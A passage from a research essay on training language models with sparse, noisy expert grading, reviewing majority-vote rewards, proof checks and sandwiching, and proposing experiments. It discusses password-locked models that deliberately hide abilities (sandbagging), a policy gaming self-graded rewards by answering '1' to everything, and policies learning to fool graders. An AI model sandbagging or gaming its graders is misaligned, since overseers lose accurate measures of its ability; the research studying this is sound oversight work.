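Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether a limited number of correct answers could prevent the collapse. They trained models on the same kind of mathematics problems, with eight outputs per problem, and used the reference answers for 20% of the problems. In the simplest runs, the reward for the rest came from majority voting.

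To choose problems, they measured the distance between the advantages under the majority answer and those under the correct answer. Suppose five of eight outputs share a wrong answer, two are correct and one gives a different wrong answer. The distance is then about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, it is only 2.8. Obtaining the correct answer is therefore most useful when some outputs are already correct but more of them share a wrong answer.

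This distance can't be calculated without knowing the answer, so the CARE method predicts it. CARE uses two small neural networks, whose inputs include how the answers are distributed and how long the outputs are. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE uses the majority answer for the problems where it seems most reliable. These are only 10% of the problems for the smallest model and 25% for the two larger ones. The second network estimates the distance for the remaining problems. CARE obtains answers for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest, more than half of all the problems, from training. Both networks learn from the answers obtained so far.

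The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority vote on every problem | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| Answers for a random 20%, votes on the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| Answers where the true distance is largest, votes on the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE, with answers for 20% | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
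| Answers for every problem | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Providing answers for a random fifth of the problems gave essentially no benefit, and most of these runs collapsed. Choosing the problems with the least certain answers worked no better. With CARE, training stayed stable and came close to the result with every answer known, although the 4-billion-parameter model fell four points short. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 21.0 with CARE, 20.9 with all the answers, and 6.4 with answers for randomly chosen problems.

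Random checking can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues dropped the self-graded problems and trained only on those with supplied correct answers, every selection rule did better, including the random one. The harm came from mistaken votes used to grade the other 80% of problems, which correct answers on a random fifth could not outweigh. A developer who can't tell good votes from bad ones would do better to train without the votes.

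This also explains why targeting mattered here but not in Ye and Benton's test. An expert answer corrects the rewards for only one problem, so the choice of problem matters. A critique helps train the proxy to judge outputs in general, so critiques of randomly chosen outputs may work just as well.

CARE would find it harder to reduce the number of answers needed on a task that the policy rarely solves. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, getting the expert's answer helps training no more than dropping the problem, which requires no answer. At p = 0.01, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups, and CARE would need to learn to find the other groups from very few examples. CARE also used answers for a fifth of the 17,398 training problems, or about 3,500, in each of two passes. An expert who took half an hour to work out each answer would need at least 1,750 hours. Each answer can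 be used to grade all eight attempts at its problem, whereas a verdict on a research plan applies only to that plan.

### One proof for each group of answers

A third approach checks the majority answer. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) drew eight outputs for each mathematics problem and used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify the most common answer. If their system found a proof, every output with that answer earned a reward. This required no reference answers and one check for every eight outputs. Of the answers that passed the check, 15.5% were still wrong, because translating a problem into formal language can introduce mistakes.

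If the system found no proof, the answer might be wrong or the search might have failed. The table compares four ways of rewarding the group in that case. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Reward when no proof is found | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero, which favours the runner-up answer | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
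| Nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Reward for an answer chosen at random | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward for the unproven majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| (Correct answers known for every problem) | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

With ResZero, the policies did as well on average as those trained with correct answers, but not on every test. The Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with correct answers scored 18.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 13.8% for the one trained with proofs, which made up the difference mainly on a broad test of knowledge.

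ResZero rewards some of the outputs that disagree with the majority. Suppose five outputs share the unproven answer, two share another and one stands alone. After GRPO's standardization, the pair get an advantage of about +1.2, the lone output gets about −2.3 and the five get almost zero. Training therefore favors the pair's answer over the majority's. Chen and colleagues describe the method as penalizing the majority, but the penalty is tiny with the setting they used.

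Random rewards did worse than no rewards for all three policies. This matches the earlier calculation that coin-flip rewards for ungraded outputs waste most of what the expert supplies. Rewarding the unproven majority was worse still for both Qwen models. Giving no reward is the safe default after a failed check.

How a training procedure uses a check can matter more than how accurate the check is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study whose checking tool was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it endorsed an answer. Giving endorsed answers more weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding all unendorsed answers made training worse.

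A human expert could replace Lean and judge one answer per group, which would cut the number of judgments eightfold. One pass through Chen and colleagues' 7,500 training problems would still take 3,750 hours, several times the earlier budget. The method also requires outputs that share a short answer. Eight research plans would each propose a different experiment, leaving no majority answer to check.

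### Many cheap labels and a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on experts. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, before most of the work on noisy rewards. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer yes-or-no questions about language and common knowledge, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with correct ones. They assumed that a correct label cost ten times as much as one from the smaller model.

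The best mix of cheap and correct labels depended on the budget. When the budget covered about 64 correct labels or fewer, using only cheap labels worked best. From about 256 to somewhat below 1,024, combining the two worked best, and above that, buying only correct labels did. Cheap labels improved the model until adding more stopped helping, and then a few correct labels improved it further.

In the middle range, using the correct labels on the questions the model was least certain about helped slightly. With 257 correct labels, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, although the standard deviations were 2 points and 1 point. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit from choosing the problems with the least certain answers, but in their method mistaken votes kept influencing the policy throughout training. Mallen and Belrose finished training on cheap labels before they began training on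 correct ones.

Mallen and Belrose also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels, which bears on premise 6. On a broad multiple-choice exam, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3-8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, or the model's earlier training, may have made this exam especially easy.

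These experiments used supervised learning, in which the label gives the model the right answer, so the model doesn't have to discover it. The questions also had yes and no answers in roughly equal numbers, so each correct label carried close to one bit. A verdict on a task with a 1% success rate carries less than a tenth of a bit. The small model that produced the cheap labels had also first trained on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, and a field without such examples would need another source of cheap labels.

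Ye and Benton's work, two years later, studies the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, with the proxy's scores as the cheap labels. Because the policy keeps changing, the developer also has to keep paying for good labels during training.

### Whether noise tolerance explains these results

None of the successful methods here relies on the argument for sparse oversight, which treats ungraded outputs as missing rewards that only slow learning. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a proxy scored every output the policy trained on. CARE and JURY-RL also used votes or proofs to reward outputs that no expert had examined. When Wang and colleagues removed the unreliable votes, the remaining problems had correct answers, so little noise remained for the policy to tolerate.

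Tolerance of noise still matters, because the policy has to learn from a proxy that makes mistakes. But in the experiments, that tolerance lasted less than 200 steps with a proxy trained only on scores, and the developers still had to update a proxy trained on critiques every few hundred steps. The results therefore replace the original argument with a different one, that the expert's gradings keep the proxy accurate on what the policy currently writes. Results on random error cannot predict how many gradings this takes, because the number depends on how quickly the policy finds new mistakes in the proxy.

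A defender can fairly say that sparse oversight should have meant this all along. The best result supports that view, since Haiku 4.5 recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the gradings. Two doubts remain about hard tasks. First, nobody in these studies tried the method on a task at which almost every attempt fails. The policies could already write stories and plans of some quality, and the scores out of 100 let the expert tell good attempts from bad ones in nearly every group. Second, the proxy may be unable to learn the expert's judgement. Ye and Benton's proxies learned from critiques written by another language model, in a style they could easily imitate. A human expert may reject a plan because of something learned in the laboratory that the proxy doesn't know, and a few thousand critiques may not be enough to teach it.

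## Experiments that could settle the question

Nobody has yet trained a policy on a task it almost always fails, using a small number of grades from people who make real mistakes. If someone did and the policy failed to improve, the cause could be the low success rate, the small number of grades or the mistakes. Four experiments could vary these causes one at a time and test whether grades teach the policy a new ability or draw out one it already has. In each, the experimenters have to know which outputs are correct but keep that information from the policy.

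### Sandwiching, and who knows the truth

Sandwiching tests a method of oversight on tasks where someone can check the result afterwards. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. The ordinary people are in the position everyone may be in with later models, except that experts can catch their mistakes.

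Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On exam questions and on questions about a story that participants had too little time to read, people using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. On each task, the researchers excluded one of the five participants for doing too well alone, because the design requires participants who are less capable than the model. The person excluded from the exam task scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the others.

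For sparse expert oversight, the grader in the middle is an expert with half an hour per output. Researchers must check the expert's grades against a more reliable source, either specialists with no time limit or a hidden answer key. With an answer key, a program can look up the verdict on any output and count each lookup as one expert grading against the budget, so researchers can simulate years of expert work in an afternoon. Three of the four experiments below can use this shortcut. The fourth studies how real experts go wrong, which simulated grading can't show.

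Neither kind of check will always be available. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, Leike (2024) points out that developers will eventually run out of better experts to hire, and that some outcomes are too dangerous to allow as a test. He also suggests deliberately inserting a flaw into an output. The altered copy is almost certainly worse than the original, so nobody needs to know how good the original was. However, it is difficult to make the inserted flaws look like natural ones.

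### What to record in every run

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what studies of this kind should report. The most important item is the correct reward, tracked alongside the reward that the policy trains on, because training reward can rise while accuracy falls. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B trained on its own majority votes, and its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. It had learned to answer "1" to nearly everything, so its answers matched the majority vote.

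The list also asks for:

- pass@k as well as pass@1
- the final checkpoint as well as the best one
- the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- several random seeds and more than one model family
- control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone
- test problems newer than the models

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A sensible minimum for a new experiment would be one model each from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could also check whether it contains the test problems.

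The best checkpoint's score is a poor measure for sparse oversight, because finding that checkpoint takes correct answers that a developer with few gradings would not have. Wang and colleagues set out to maximize this score in the CARE experiments.

Researchers should also describe the checker that supplies the correct reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that a benchmark score depends on the checker's configuration, which papers almost never report. According to Gupta and Joshi, four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers when those answers were written in different but equivalent forms.

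Seeds matter because many gaps in this field are small. On 500 test problems with one attempt each and a score near 50%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about three points from chance alone, so a gap of less than six points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Noise at different starting success rates

This experiment asks whether noise that a policy tolerates at p = 0.5 is still tolerable at p = 0.01.

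The tasks are puzzles of adjustable length, generated by a program after the models' training data ends. RandomCalculation already generates fresh problems this way, but here the reward should be strictly right or wrong. Each model gets puzzle lengths at which it succeeds 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. Using only one kind of puzzle keeps the subject equally unfamiliar as p changes.

Sixteen attempts per problem, as in the difficulty filter of Rahman and colleagues, can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. But the experimenters can estimate the success rate p for each puzzle length instead of each puzzle. With 32,000 attempts across a few hundred puzzles of the same length, a success rate of 0.1% gives about 32 successes, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

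There are five noise conditions. One has accurate rewards and one has coin flips. The other three all have J = 0.6 but divide the mistakes differently:

- 20% of each kind (a = b = 0.2)
- false positives only (a = 0.4, b = 0)
- false negatives only (a = 0, b = 0.4)

The noise should strike single outputs, since reversing whole groups does nothing when every output in the group is wrong.

The main measurement is how many outputs the policy needs to double its odds of success, for example from a 1% success rate to about 2%, or from 50% to 67%. At each starting success rate, dividing the number needed with noisy rewards by the number needed with accurate rewards shows how many times more outputs the noise requires. Four success rates, five noise conditions, three model families and three seeds make 180 runs. With a limit of a million outputs each, the runs need at most 180 million automated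 checks and no expert time.

No study discussed here varies both reward noise and the policy's starting success rate. Rahman and colleagues varied the share of wrong reference answers from 0 to 90%, but only on problems that the policy sometimes solved. Prakash and Buvanesh started from zero successes, but with accurate rewards.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, came close to such an experiment this October without training on noisy rewards. For each output, they stored a compressed copy of the weight change that would make that output more likely, which let them calculate the update that any set of rewards would produce from the same outputs. They scored the agreement between two updates as 1 if the updates point the same way on average, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. On Qwen3-1.7B, the updates from accurate rewards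 and from rewards with 20% flipped at random had an agreement of 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error.

This confirms premise 1 directly, but only for groups in which accurate rewards produce an update, which were 164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B. At p = 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 outputs would qualify, and mistaken rewards in the other 85% would add scatter that the measurement leaves out. Applying the method to all groups at each success rate would be an inexpensive first step.

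### A fixed number of gradings

This experiment compares ways to use a fixed number of gradings. The policy writes 100,000 outputs to mathematics problems with short answers. The budget is 1,000 or 10,000 expert gradings per run, so q is 1% or 10%. A program does the grading accurately, one output at a time, and never reveals an answer. Half of the runs use problems that the policy solves 30% of the time, and the other half use problems that it solves 2% of the time.

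The runs differ in what happens to the ungraded outputs:

- the run drops them
- they count as failures
- a coin flip rewards them
- the policy's own majority vote rewards them
- a proxy grader scores them

The proxy learns from critiques, as in Ye and Benton's method. A strong model that can see the reference answer writes the critiques, so the comments are detailed and the verdicts are correct.

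The expert checks either random groups of outputs or targeted ones. The targeted runs use the first part of the budget to train a small model to predict which groups contain a correct output, then use the rest to check those groups. This could help a great deal on the harder problems. If the predictions raise the share of correct outputs among those graded from 2% to 20%, each verdict carries about 0.72 bits instead of 0.14. A tenth of the gradings should stay random in every run, because error rates measured only on targeted outputs would be misleading.

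The expert grades whole groups so that GRPO always has something to compare. Evidence from outside language models gives this modest support. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained simulated agents from comparisons between attempts. It reports that, for a similar number of comparisons, comparing every pair at a few moments worked far better than comparing one pair at every moment. In its lunar-lander task, though, the two methods did almost equally well, reaching 102% and 98% of the score obtained by comparing every pair at every moment.

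The results should be compared with three control runs. The first gets accurate rewards for all 100,000 outputs, and the second gets coin flips for all of them. The third gets coin flips for only as many outputs as the expert would have graded and drops the rest. This last control is needed because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with very sparse random rewards, so a gain from 1,000 gradings might not come from the expert's judgment.

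Five treatments, two ways of choosing, two budgets and two success rates make 40 conditions. With three model families and three seeds, real experts would need nearly a million hours to do the roughly two million gradings. The simulated version takes none of their time. Afterwards, one run of the best method at the lower budget would take human experts 500 hours, which is feasible.

The nearest equivalent is the CARE study, in which Wang and colleagues also varied the budget. With the smallest model, CARE matched training on all the answers when it used 40% of them, and outperformed it with 80%. But each answer was used to grade eight outputs, and they did not test a trained proxy that critiques outputs or vary the starting success rate.

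### Models with a known hidden ability

To separate elicitation from learning, researchers need a model whose ability they know in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and used the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

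A few good worked solutions were often enough. On code and mathematics, four were about as effective as 512. Training with only right-or-wrong verdicts still recovered most of the ability on programming and on criticising code. It did much worse on mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer. The successful runs also used many verdicts. One method generated and scored 640 outputs in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. Experts would need 16,000 hours to score that many.

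The proposed experiment adds a second model that is known to lack the skill. A pretrained model may already have any ordinary skill, so the experiment should use an invented one, such as 32 arbitrary operations on lists of digits. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small locked models from scratch on a similar task, and found that unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning.

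The locked model learns to perform the 32 operations only when given a password. A second model gets the same amount of training but sees only the weak model's answers, both with and without the password. Both models then start with the same visible success rate, about 10%, so that there are some correct answers to reward.

Each model trains under four conditions: accurate rewards for every output, 1,000 accurate grades, 1,000 grades assigned by coin flip, and four worked solutions from an expert. Training covers only 16 of the operations, and the test includes the other 16. Greenblatt and colleagues found that worked solutions from one area also unlocked others, even some locked with different passwords. A model that is recovering a hidden skill should therefore improve on operations it never practised. The twin can't improve on them, because the operations are arbitrary.

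The coin-flip condition matters because locks can be easy to break. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more of the weak model's own answers, the models got slightly better on two of the four tasks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erased most implanted behaviours. If coin flips also unlock the model, a recovery under expert gradings is not evidence that the gradings caused it.

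Two other 2026 papers help with the construction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check that any deliberately altered model shows the new behaviour, keeps its general ability and still produces natural-looking outputs. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 locked models built from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with five seeds for each lock that needed training.

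Eight conditions with three families and five seeds make 120 runs. The 30 that use 1,000 accurate gradings would take human experts 15,000 hours, but here a program that has the answers can do the grading. The October paper also cites a result from earlier in the year. Researchers fine-tuned locked models on a weak model's annotated work, then ran reinforcement learning with the weak model as the grader. This recovered almost all the hidden performance, so a poor grader can be enough when the model already has the ability. Neither that study nor the work of Greenblatt and colleagues included a twin model without the ability.

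Success with locked models would still give an optimistic estimate. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the skills they hid may be easier to bring out than natural ones, because they had just trained the model in those skills.

### Recorded expert mistakes in place of random ones

The last experiment takes the mistakes that experts really make and compares them with random mistakes at the same rates.

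Programming tasks are suitable for these experiments. Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them, while hidden tests supplied the answer. A sandwiching experiment could use the same arrangement. Experienced engineers would have half an hour to read each repair to a real piece of software, without running it, and a thorough test suite would then check the repair. Because tests also accept some wrong programs, other engineers would re-examine the repair with no time limit whenever the first engineers and the tests disagreed.

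The policy writes eight outputs for each of 256 tasks that it solves about 30% of the time. At that rate, about 94% of the tasks get both a success and a failure among their eight outputs. Grading all 2,048 outputs takes 1,024 hours. If the engineers and the tests disagree on 15% of the outputs, and each disagreement takes two hours to settle, the total rises to about 1,640 hours.

Before training anything, the experimenters can use the method of Wilson and colleagues to compute the updates that would result from the experts' verdicts, from accurate verdicts, and from accurate verdicts randomly flipped at the experts' own rates of a and b. They can also use the simpler measure that *QED-Nano* (2026) used to choose a grader for mathematical proofs, which is the average difference between a grader's advantages and those of a trusted grader across several solutions to the same problem. Being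 equally harsh on every output doesn't affect an expert's score on this measure, and it doesn't affect the GRPO update either.

Wilson and colleagues have already shown that the effect of reward errors can depend heavily on which outputs they fall on. They made two sets of rewards for the same outputs, each about 20% wrong. With random errors, agreement between the resulting update and the one from accurate rewards was about 1. When the errors fell on the longest correct outputs and the shortest wrong ones, agreement dropped to 0.29. With 31% of rewards wrong by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

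Their explanation is that training adds up the updates from a whole batch of prompts. A prompt's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answer to it, and the other prompts account for the rest. Mistakes cancel out across the batch unless they share a feature, in which case they push the policy in the same direction every time. An expert who trusts confident prose would make mistakes that share a feature.

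The only real graders in their comparison were models. A reward model trained on preferences agreed with accurate rewards at 0.98, a small but reliable shortfall. In a less encouraging finding from Gupta and Joshi's survey, model judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than it started, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. If an 81% judge erred at random and equally in both directions, its Youden's J would be 0.62, and the policy should have improved.

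Agreement before training isn't enough, however. Majority votes pointed the same way as accurate rewards at almost every stage that Wilson and colleagues could measure. Yet after 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the policy's most common answer was right had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with accurate rewards.

A training stage is therefore necessary, but the policy will write outputs that no expert has graded. A model trained to imitate the experts' verdicts, including the wrong ones, could serve as the verifier for this first policy. A second policy trains on accurate rewards with random flips at the same error rates, and a third on accurate rewards without flips. The engineers then grade 200 outputs from each policy halfway through training and at the end, which adds 1,200 gradings, or 600 hours. These gradings show whether the first policy gets better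 at fooling the real experts or only the model that imitates them.

The experiment would take about 2,240 expert hours, a little over one person's working year, for one model family and one seed. Each part has a precedent, but none of the studies discussed here has compared recorded human mistakes with random ones in this way.

### What each side expects

The table's middle columns give the result each side should expect. In the hidden-ability experiment, the sides disagree about what the gradings do, since a defender can accept elicitation and still want experts to grade.

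| Experiment | If noise tolerance carries over | If it does not | Results that would leave the dispute open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at different success rates | With J = 0.6, noise costs two to three times as many outputs at every success rate | At p = 0.01, noise costs about 46 times as many with both kinds of mistake and 68 times with false positives only | Even accurate rewards bring no gain at low p, or noisy runs reach the limit of a million outputs |
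| Fixed number of gradings | 1,000 gradings beat 1,000 coin flips even when the run drops the ungraded outputs | Only 10,000 gradings or the proxy grader beat the coin flips | The proxy helps at p = 0.3 and fails at p = 0.02, or helps in one model family only |
| Hidden ability | 1,000 gradings improve both the locked model and its twin, so they teach | They improve only the locked model, including on unpractised operations, so they elicit | Coin flips open the lock too, or neither model improves |
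| Recorded expert mistakes | Experts' verdicts train the policy as well as random mistakes at the same rates | They train it worse, and the engineers approve more wrong outputs as training goes on | The policy fools the imitator but not the engineers, or the experts make too few mistakes to compare |

The figures of 46 and 68 come from the earlier formula, which assumes that the policy can be wrong in many different ways. A result of ten times would therefore fit neither prediction, though it would still make expert oversight much more expensive. The limit of a million outputs could also hide the answer. If accurate rewards need more than about 22,000 outputs to double the odds, a run that is 46 times slower will reach the limit before doubling them.

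The experts could also make too few mistakes for the last experiment to be informative. If they approve 10% of the wrong repairs, the 2,048 gradings will include about 143 false positives, enough to look for a pattern. If they approve only 2%, there will be about 29, and a shared blind spot could easily go unnoticed.

The simulated gradings, the locked models and the comparison of update directions should come first because they are the cheapest. If none of the methods can improve a policy at p = 0.02 with 10,000 gradings from a simulated expert who never errs, there is little reason to pay human experts to try the same thing. If any of them can, the 2,240 hours for recorded mistakes become worth spending, because the remaining doubt would be about the experts.
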